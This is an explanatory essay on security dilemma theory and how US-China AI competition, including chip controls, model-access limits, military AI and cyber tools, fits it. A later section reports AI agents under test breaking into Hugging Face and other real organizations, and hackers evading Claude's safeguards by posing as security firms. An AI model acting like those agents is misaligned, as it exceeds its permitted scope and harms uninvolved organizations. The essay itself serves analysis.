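# The security dilemma and spiral dynamics in state AI development

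## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma arises when the measures that make one state safer make other states less safe. A government that fears attack buys weapons. Its neighbor cannot be sure what the weapons are for and buys some too, and both countries end up poorer and more nervous even though neither wanted a fight. Scholars developed the idea during the Cold War, with navies, armies and nuclear missiles in mind. It now comes up regularly in arguments about how states, chiefly the United States and China, compete over advanced artificial intelligence.

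Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, work through scientific problems or draft letters. Developers train these models by running huge quantities of data through specialized chips. The chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them are together called compute. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the file of weights and enough compute can run the model as its developer does, and a thief can copy that file like any other.

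Security dilemma theory is older than state AI development and is easiest to learn from cases involving ships, forts and railways, because their outcomes are known.

### Fear without a villain

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Writers on international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only the lack of authority, not chaos. Each group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, the process has no natural stopping point, and Herz described it as a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

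The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same conclusion at the same time in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). People at war see only the enemy's sins, he observed, but long afterwards a historian often finds that both parties were half right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them against each other. According to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), he thought the predicament came from a "Hobbesian" fear (after Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who described life without a common ruler), which hides peaceful intentions and persuades even governments anxious to avoid war that war is coming. In his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would ever overcome this suspicion. Herz was less gloomy on that point. The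 reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought Butterfield's generosity toward both sides verged on an excess of Christian charity, because the power of bad men is never negligible.

Most later writers use the definition given by Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He wrote that the dilemma exists when many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure "decrease the security of others". The dilemma depends on three conditions.

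One is the missing authority. A government that disarms in exchange for a promise has nobody to call if the other side breaks it.

Another is uncertainty about intentions, which better intelligence cannot fully remove. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a correct reading of a rival today may be wrong in ten years. Leaders also tend to misjudge how frightening they look. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country with aggressive plans had cause to fear it, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only count as evidence of Soviet guilt.

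The last condition is that the tools of protection can also be used to attack. Inside a country this is often untrue, since a householder who puts bars on the windows doesn't threaten the neighbours. But Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that big could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany started to build a powerful navy before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas British superiority at sea put Berlin in no such danger. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British fleet also threatened German colonies and trade, which the Germans knew well and the British often overlooked.

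### When the trouble is greed

Plenty of rivalries are not security dilemmas at all. Sometimes one state wants what another has, and the other is right to be afraid.

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) uses the word "greedy" for a state with reasons to expand other than its own security. He prefers it to "aggressive" or "expansionist" because a state may seize territory out of fear as well as greed, and those words don't distinguish the two motives. A security seeker wants only to keep what it has, though greedy states can be frightened too. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but the same firmness toward an insecure state may increase the fear that caused the trouble. That second possibility is the core of what Jervis called the spiral model.

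A state's conduct alone is a poor guide to whether it wants to expand or only to protect what it has. In 1799 the Directory, then the government of France, sought no new conquests. It wanted to protect the Republic and its satellite regimes in Holland, Switzerland and Italy, which is admittedly a broad idea of the status quo. It attacked because it believed that only quick victories would break up the coalition against it. An expansionist state can also be mistaken for a defensive one. Partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, the British took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but with Hitler it helped to destroy Europe.

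Jervis did not see security dilemmas everywhere. Years later he asked whether the Cold War had been one and concluded that the dilemma had not caused it. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that this conclusion stunned him.

Rivals are in a security dilemma if their rivalry would end once both sides were guaranteed safety. If it would continue, they have a conflict of interest, though fear may also play a part.

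### A game with numbers

A British army memo of 1903, quoted by Jervis, illustrates the reasoning behind a security dilemma. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain a considerable *defensive* advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain a considerable *offensive* one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, at some expense. On this reasoning, Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memo leaves out the case in which neither country builds.

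With that case included again, we can give each outcome a number for how much a state likes it. The numbers are only illustrative, and they are the same for the rival.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

Each government prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Suppose one government believes that its rival will show restraint with probability p. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth 4p. Building is worth 3 if the rival shows restraint and 2 otherwise, so on average it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3.

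So a government that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back should build (2.6 against 2.4), even though it would most like both to hold back and its rival may feel the same. If each government learns that the other is only 60 percent sure, each can work out that the other will build, and p drops to zero.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. All the hunters would rather share the stag, but one may chase the rabbit because he doubts that the others will stay.

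Now raise the payoff for building alone from 3 to 5, and leave everything else as it was. Building is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would need 4p to exceed 2 + 3p, hence a probability above 2, and there is no such thing. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by building. Both build, and both get 2 where they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust cures it if the game happens once. (If the same two parties expect to go on playing indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible again, because each has future gains to lose.)

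Greed is the obvious explanation for the extra payoff, but Glaser notes that a pure security seeker can have the same preferences when it faces a greedy rival, because weakening that rival or taking a buffer zone would make it safer. Some of his game-theorist colleagues object that payoffs should not change with the type of opponent, and he grants that a proper treatment needs a game with several rounds. Even so, suspicion can turn one game into the other as well as lower p.

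Mutual building leaves both states worse off than mutual restraint, even if the two buildups cancel. Glaser points out a gap in Jervis's explanation of this. A rival's response explains why a state is less safe than it was just after its own buildup, but not why it is less safe than before anyone built anything. Wasted money is part of the answer. The rest is political, since each side may come out of the exchange with a worse opinion of the other's motives, and so with more reason to expect an attack.

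Jervis thought the danger of holding back alone drove the dilemma most strongly. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence a government needs from 2/3 to 1/2. Raising it to 1.8, which is hardly worse than the payoff for a race, lowers the needed confidence to 1/6. The American dispute over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb was largely about this payoff. Opponents of the program believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

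### Two variables and four worlds

What sets these payoffs? Much of it is geography and politics, but Jervis singled out two features of military technology and posture.

The offense-defense balance is about whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. Jervis splits this into two questions. One concerns money: how much must a state spend on defense to offset a dollar that its rival spends on attack? If fifty cents will do, then the rival's extra dollar calls for fifty cents, which calls for at most twenty-five in reply, and the race peters out. The other question concerns timing, and asks whether, with the forces already in hand, it pays to strike first. When it does, a crisis becomes dangerous in itself, since a government that expects war cannot afford to let the enemy choose the day. (Belief in a first-mover advantage can have this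 effect even when the belief is false.)

Offense-defense distinguishability is the degree to which an observer can tell forces for defense from forces for attack. If the two look different, security seekers can recognize each other, states get some warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive forces, and a treaty can ban the weapons that are good for attack. Between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga mocked the idea, saying that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis concedes much of this. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Buying offensive weapons also doesn't prove greed, because a security seeker may need them to win back lost ground or to keep a promise to an ally.

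Still, he argues that some cases are clear, such as fixed forts, which cannot invade anyone. For harder cases, his discussion of tanks suggests asking whether a state would want the weapon if its rival did not have it. In 1940, France needed tanks only because Germany had them, but Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines.

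Nuclear weapons can make defenses threatening. If peace rests on each side's ability to retaliate, then a system that protects a state's own cities counts as offensive, because that state could strike without fearing retaliation.

Jervis combined the two variables into a grid.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still be safe enough |
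| **Attack and defense look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; warning comes first | Doubly stable |

The doubly dangerous world is the worst one for states that seek only security. They have to buy the same arms as aggressors, because no other kind exists, and they have reason to strike first. Arms races are likely, and crises tend to become wars. Jervis could find no perfect example, but Europe before 1914 came close because its leaders believed that the next war would be short and that whoever moved first would win. In a nuclear version, each side would rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at the other's vulnerable missiles.

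The security dilemma is much weaker when defense has the advantage, even if offensive and defensive weapons look alike. An increase in one state's strength still worries its neighbor, but it adds more to the first state's safety than it takes from the neighbor's, so governments can react slowly. They can't infer a rival's intentions from the type of weapons it builds, so they judge by the number. This can mislead them, because a rival that seems to have far too many arms may just be very afraid. Jervis thought these conditions held for most of history. Fortifications usually made attacking harder than defending, but the armies and mobile guns behind them could also be used to attack.

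If offense has the advantage but can be distinguished from defense, a state can visibly choose a defensive posture, so the security dilemma disappears. Danger remains because an aggressor could win, and if the advantage is large enough, even a peaceful state may prefer to attack before it is attacked. Jervis gives a hypothetical example in which two powers rely on submarine-based missiles and both have become very good at hunting submarines. A peaceful power could show that it was peaceful by declining to hunt. Jervis doubted that it would, because governments want more protection than the other side's fear of retaliation, and a government that knows it would never attack has trouble imagining that its submarine hunters frighten anyone.

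In the doubly stable world, defense has the advantage and defensive forces can be distinguished from offensive ones. States that only want security have no reason to buy offensive forces, so a state that buys them reveals its aggressive intentions. Jervis's example is again Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, but as it would have been if its leaders had understood their own technology. Trenches and machine guns heavily favored the defender, and France and Germany could both have made themselves nearly impregnable. The same years therefore fall in opposite corners of the grid, depending on whether one classifies them by the weapons or by what the generals believed about them. This is a serious caution for anyone applying the scheme to a new technology, because governments act on what they believe about it.

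The historical record also poses a problem for the scheme. Glaser cites a 1995 paper by James Fearon, who argued that the frequency of war over broad historical periods contradicts what the offense-defense balance would predict.

### Is the dilemma real, and is there a way out?

Randall Schweller asked the first of these questions in a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?" He argued that if all states wanted only security, and all of them knew it, none would have a reason to arm. States arm because there is a predator among them, and arming against a real predator is sensible. On this argument, there is no security dilemma in either case.

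He is right about the extreme case, since both sides in the stag hunt above hold back when p = 1. But p is almost never 1, and the dilemma comes from the remaining doubt. Glaser, drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, explains that a little doubt is enough. If a rival thinks a state might already feel safe, the state's new arms look like evidence of greed, even though it bought them out of fear. Even perfect knowledge of a state's current intentions would not remove the dilemma, because its future leaders may have different ones. Glaser also rejects the claim that the dilemma disappears when one state is greedy. Greedy states want security too, so how others arm against them can still make them more or less dangerous.

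John Mearsheimer criticizes the concept from the other direction. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he accepts that fear drives states but argues that it leaves them no room for restraint. No government can know how much power will be enough or what its rivals will want later, so a sensible great power keeps trying to gain at the others' expense, ideally until it dominates its region. On this view, states that seek only security behave just like greedy ones. Rosato's *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) reviews the record from 1871 to 1990 and reaches a similar conclusion, that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

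In a reply he first made in the 1990s in "Realists as Optimists", Glaser accepts Mearsheimer's premises but disputes what follows from them. He distinguishes power from security, because a buildup that provokes a stronger response, or convinces a rival that the state is greedy, can leave the state with more weapons and less safety. Where defense has the advantage, or where defensive forces are recognizable, two states can be secure at once, and competition is then the risky policy. His example in the *Foreign Affairs* essay is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially gave up missile defenses so that each could keep its ability to retaliate. Mearsheimer's supporters can answer that the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and Jervis himself admitted that such treaties have been rare.

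One treaty is enough to show that restraint between armed rivals is possible, but scholars still disagree about how often the conditions for it hold. Rosato thinks they almost never do. Jervis and Glaser think it depends on the technology and on what each side can see of the other's technology.

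## How one state's AI measures alarm another

A 1903 British memo described the same railway as defensive if Britain built it and offensive if Russia did. American and Chinese officials now describe each other's AI policies in much the same way. Washington describes its technology restrictions as protection, while Beijing calls them an effort to hold China back. Beijing then restricts its own exports and calls this a response, which American officials take as another reason to worry about depending on China.

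### Building larger models

Companies usually train larger models to win customers, but Beijing has less reason to believe this when an official American body says the goal is to develop advanced AI before China does. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach artificial general intelligence, by which it meant systems at least as good as people at every mental task. It also recommended multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

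The commission feared that China would get there first, so its members could see the proposal as defensive. The original Manhattan Project was defensive in the same way. The United States started it out of fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb, and learned late in the war that the German program had made little progress. By then the Americans nearly had a bomb, and they went on to use it against Japan. A Chinese official who knows this history has some reason to question the purpose of a second such program.

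Congress is free to ignore the commission, but the idea of a race persisted after its report. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025), writing in Beijing, cites the emphasis on "winning the AI race" in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Xiao writes that, from China's perspective, American policy aims to contain Chinese AI and preserve US hegemony.

Beijing's main AI plan of the following year, "AI Plus", set targets for spreading AI through the economy, and Beijing did not announce a Manhattan Project of its own. But Chinese companies kept releasing stronger models, which alarm Washington in turn. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Mythos, a leading model from the American developer Anthropic.

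American officials blame part of this progress on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that Chinese models come out too soon after the American ones for this to be true, and called the charge "AI hegemonism". In a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Chinese side adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Outsiders can hardly check either claim. So a gain that Beijing regards as earned looks like theft to Washington and becomes an argument for new restrictions. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers already fear an American ban on their open-weight models, which anyone can download.

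### Denying chips to a rival

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a license. The department gave mostly military reasons, saying the chips could help China design weapons and make faster decisions in battle, but it also cited mass surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech, saying that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

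These reasons imply different policies. A government that wants to keep chips out of missiles can stop adding restrictions once it has done that, but one that wants the largest possible lead has no stopping point and counts even its rival's ordinary commercial progress as a loss. The historian Chris Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that American officials already believed in 2022 that having the leading AI companies and data centers at home would add to American power, especially against China. He thinks events have proved them right.

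Beijing responded to the broader reason for the US semiconductor export controls. On October 8, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of turning technology into a weapon and said it could not stop China's development, as Jeong reported in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. Both governments have added restrictions since then.

| Date | Washington's step | What Beijing did next |
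|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stops sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Complains to the World Trade Organization; in July 2023 announces licenses for exports of gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Widens the controls on chips and equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and of dual-use goods to its military |
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on imports from most of the world | Restricts exports of seven rare earths |
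| September 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies | Broadens the rare-earth controls; in November, after a truce, both sides suspend their latest steps for a year |
| June 2026 | Suspends foreign access to two Anthropic models | Discusses limits on foreign access to Chinese models |
| November 2026 | Controls chips in foreign data centers that rent to Chinese companies | Threatens countermeasures, then extends its pause on the minerals ban |

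The exchange was less orderly than it looks in the table. China imposed its rare-earth controls of April 2025 in response to tariffs, which had little to do with AI. It also took several steps that don't correspond to any single American measure. In August 2026, for example, it put seven US technology entities on a sanctions list, as the law firm CMS describes in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

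Beijing chose minerals because it controls the supply, not because of any connection with AI. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Such retaliation is alarming in itself. American officials call critical minerals a national security priority and urge other economies to rely less on China, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Even during the truce, Beijing kept its separate ban on exports to American military users.

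Several American measures closed off ways that Chinese companies had found around earlier measures. When the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran its export controls, said that loopholes had undermined national security for too long. Beijing told the United States to correct its mistakes and end its "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Trump endurece regras para evitar que subsidiárias chinesas acessem chips*.

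Another gap in export controls resulted from a US policy choice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for chip exports to much of the world. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help keep the technology from foreign adversaries, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and for about a year foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could apparently buy top chips without a license, until the Commerce Department issued new guidance on May 31, 2026. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, according to Financial Express's *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*.

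To an American official, each of these rules completes an effort begun in 2022. A Chinese trade expert whose analysis appears in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* saw the effort expanding. American guidance in May 2025 had warned that using American chips to train or run Chinese models could have consequences, and the expert inferred that Washington wanted to reduce demand for Chinese AI as well as cut the supply of technology to companies such as Huawei.

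### The controls of November 2026

Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in foreign data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia, which was legal because the chips never entered China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted the practice. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 chips, a small fraction of what a developer needs to train a frontier model.

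The rule can also cover chips already in place if a data center later takes on Chinese customers above that level. Separately, it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for smuggling. Chinese companies may still rent from data centers inside the United States.

The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that renting a controlled chip from abroad can raise the same policy concerns as shipping it to China. Beijing's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened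 countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The U.S. chip rule can be described as closing a loophole or as adding a new restriction, and the fallout could depend on which description Beijing accepts, according to Michael Deng, an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Both descriptions are accurate, because the two governments measure from different starting points. Washington compares the rule with the purpose of the 2022 controls. Beijing compares it with what Chinese companies could do a week earlier, and with a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. By Beijing's measure, the loss was large. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S.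 shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign compute made up 24 percent of China's AI computing resources and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent.

Beijing's first practical response was much milder than its language. Its pause on the minerals ban was due to expire on November 27, and it could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. On November 24 it extended the pause by two months. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, said that Chinese officials saw divisions inside the American administration behind the latest curbs, and so had reason to protect their relationship with Trump. They had some evidence for this view. A news report, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described a Commerce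 Department rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. A government that attributes a rival's act to infighting has less reason to retaliate than one that sees a deliberate plan.

The slower response is industrial. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, gave up a $150 million deal to lease computing capacity in Indonesia, while investors bid up shares in China's largest chipmaker. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said that Beijing's priority was to stop depending on the United States within two or three years. That would make China safer and deprive Washington of its main means of pressuring Chinese AI. By November 29, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was already promising tighter controls if Washington confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances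 domestic alternatives* (2026).

### Withholding models and guarding laboratories

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Earlier controls had covered chips and equipment, but this one covered the AI itself, which LBC called a major escalation in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The order applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

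The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and it called the order a misunderstanding. Nothing in this account points to any action by China.

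Over the following weeks, Chinese officials nonetheless met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's best models, according to a Reuters report of July 7. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) argues that Beijing held the talks because it had seen Washington gain control over the release of dangerous tools and wanted a similar power. RANE reports that officials also discussed making theft or leaks of Chinese AI technology an offense under the National Security Law of 2015. Separate Chinese regulations already let the authorities stop citizens from traveling abroad in cases that involve technology exports.

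This is weaker evidence for a security dilemma than the exchange over chips, since a government may copy a useful power without feeling threatened. But China would lose an advantage by adopting this power. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the American order could drive users toward open models, including Chinese ones, because neither governments nor developers can control access to a model that people run on their own computers. If Beijing was ready to give up some of that advantage, it probably took the security argument seriously.

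Guarding an AI laboratory protects model weights from theft, but it also deprives rival states of information. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, observed that commercial markets help each government learn what the other's AI can do, and that strict controls on both sides would remove this source. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but foreign governments have to guess how good an unreleased model is, and a worried government is likely to overestimate it.

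### Buying AI for the armed forces

Military AI purchases are the closest parallel to the ships and guns of older security dilemma theory. Official documents from the United States and China each describe the other country's pursuit of military technology as a threat. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in February 2019, justified new investment partly by saying that Chinese and Russian spending on military AI threatened to erode American advantages. That July, a Chinese defense white paper accused the United States of using technological innovation to seek absolute military superiority. It warned that China faced a growing technological gap and listed AI among the technologies changing war.

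In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons and vehicles within two years. Its stated purpose was to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. An American planner would call that deterrence, but a Chinese planner thinking about Taiwan would also see the drones as a way for the United States to win a war there.

It is hard to say which side started this cycle of alarm. Chinese worries about American military technology go back at least to the Gulf War of 1991, and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2026) finds that these worries made technological self-reliance more urgent for Beijing. Citing a rival's spending also helps win a larger budget, so documents that cite it probably overstate how much fear drives purchases.

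Meserole thought that AI would worsen the security dilemma because neither its power nor its best military use was known. In the 1930s the great powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but not how Germany would combine them. He suggested that armed forces demonstrate their AI capabilities, and praised a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones for reducing uncertainty. The test may well have alarmed the American navy too.

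### When nobody gave the order

AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also alarm a foreign government through actions that no person chose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

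The Hugging Face break-in caused no quarrel between governments, since the attacker and the victim were both American. But OpenAI's timeline shows how a similar attack across borders could cause one. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its agents had probably done it.

Suppose the victim had been a Chinese bank. On July 17 Beijing asks whether the Americans are responsible. The White House checks with its intelligence agencies and says no, sincerely but mistakenly. Three days later an American company admits that its software caused the incident by accident. A government that had done it deliberately might say the same thing, so to many in Beijing the admission would look like a cover story and the earlier denial like a lie.

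American officials would be no more trusting. Miller writes that Alibaba has ties to the Chinese military, which the company denies. Investigators who traced an intrusion to Alibaba's servers would be unlikely to accept that it was an engineering mistake. Neither government could prevent the problem simply by ordering its own hackers to hold back. The break-ins happened, but the diplomatic consequences are still hypothetical. A similar break-in abroad would do the most harm in a crisis, when both sides already expect an attack.

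### A security dilemma, but an arms race?

In an essay on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao argues that US-China competition in AI has many features of a security dilemma, and takes four elements of the concept from Herz. No binding treaty or international body governs AI. The two governments suspect each other's intentions, as Washington did when China announced its "Made in China 2025" industrial program and Beijing did when Washington tightened export controls. They compete to protect themselves, and everyone ends up less secure.

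The first two elements fit well. For the third, Xiao mostly describes wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and a general turn toward protectionism, although chip and mineral controls would have been better evidence. For the fourth, Xiao's evidence includes an American defense survey and the 2025 Munich Security Report, which show widespread insecurity but not that competition over AI caused it. Xiao also doesn't ask whether the rivalry would end if both countries were guaranteed safety. If Washington wanted to lead in AI for profit or prestige, or Beijing wanted to control Taiwan, the same restrictions and suspicions could appear without a security dilemma causing them.

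Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition many people call an AI arms race is not one. Scholars generally define an arms race as rivals increasing their military spending or forces at an abnormal rate in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or some 0.7 percent of its total budget, whereas Britain and Germany put a large share of their military budgets into warships before 1914.

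Scharre thought that military AI could create a security dilemma even without large budgets, leaving both sides less safe. If each military fears that the other will field AI first, both may rush systems into service without proper testing. Both may also hand decisions to machines because the other side's machines are faster.

His test could produce a different result as budgets grow. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which suggests rapid growth, although the category does not exactly match the one in the earlier estimate. The test also leaves out commercial data centers, on which companies spend far more. If those count as military capability, the increase in spending is certainly abnormal. But an arms race also requires rivals to drive each other's spending, as the German fleet led Parliament to pay for more dreadnoughts in 1909. Investors would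 probably have paid for most American data centers without any Chinese competition.

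## Whether offensive and defensive AI can be told apart

Jervis separated the question of whether defense is easier than attack from the question of whether an observer can tell them apart. For example, an AI tool might make every country's computers harder to break into, yet look exactly like an attack tool to a government that doesn't own it.

AI also covers too many technologies for a single answer. Software that finds mistakes in other software has little in common with software that steers a drone onto a tank. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah add in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that one system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

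### The same search for flaws

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider steal data or take control of the machine. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day vulnerability if the people who make and use the program don't know about it, because the makers have had zero days to fix it. Owners and attackers do the same work to find these flaws, often with the same tools, but an owner then writes a repair, or patch, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret and works out how to exploit it.

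In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering and worked out how to exploit many of them.

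Anthropic had a commercial interest in these claims, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, suggested that people were starting to see the company as the boy who cried wolf. But Tangermann reports in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried Mythos for itself and judged it a step up from earlier models. The institute also called AI's cyber abilities "dual use".

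ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions to the model's announcement, reports that Anthropic said it had not deliberately trained Mythos for some of its hacking abilities, which came with general improvement. If so, a government can't prove its good intentions by declining to build a hacking model, because any developer that makes its model much better at programming may end up with one anyway.

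Watching how people use a model also doesn't reliably show whether the use is offensive or defensive. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company detected an espionage operation by what it says was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude, the company's AI, against dozens of targets, and Tangermann writes that they got around its safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate cybersecurity organizations. This worked because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A foreign government would find it even harder to tell them apart, because it cannot read the requests as Anthropic could.

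### Breaking in to look around

The best warning of a cyberattack comes from inside the attacker's own network, where an intruder can see which tools the attacker is building and which targets it plans to hit. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that states therefore break into each other's networks for defensive reasons, and that a state that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering warning or preparing an attack.

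Suppose a government that only wants to protect itself breaks into a rival's network to learn the rival's plans. It copies some documents, damages nothing and leaves itself a hidden way back in. If the rival's technicians find the hidden entrance, they may be unable to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack, because a serious cyberattack takes long preparation and requires access before the war begins. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis helped to write, one of which treats attack as a lesser included case of espionage. Anyone who can get in to read files can usually delete them too.

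The rival therefore has to allow for an attack, and would naturally break into the first government's networks to find out more. Each government then has the means to damage the other, though both wanted only warning.

Lohn counts penetrating rival networks among the ways governments defend their countries. For example, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had entered a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and used what it saw to warn the Americans about an attack on the State Department. The Dutch had a good defensive reason for the intrusion, but Russian officials had no reason to believe that.

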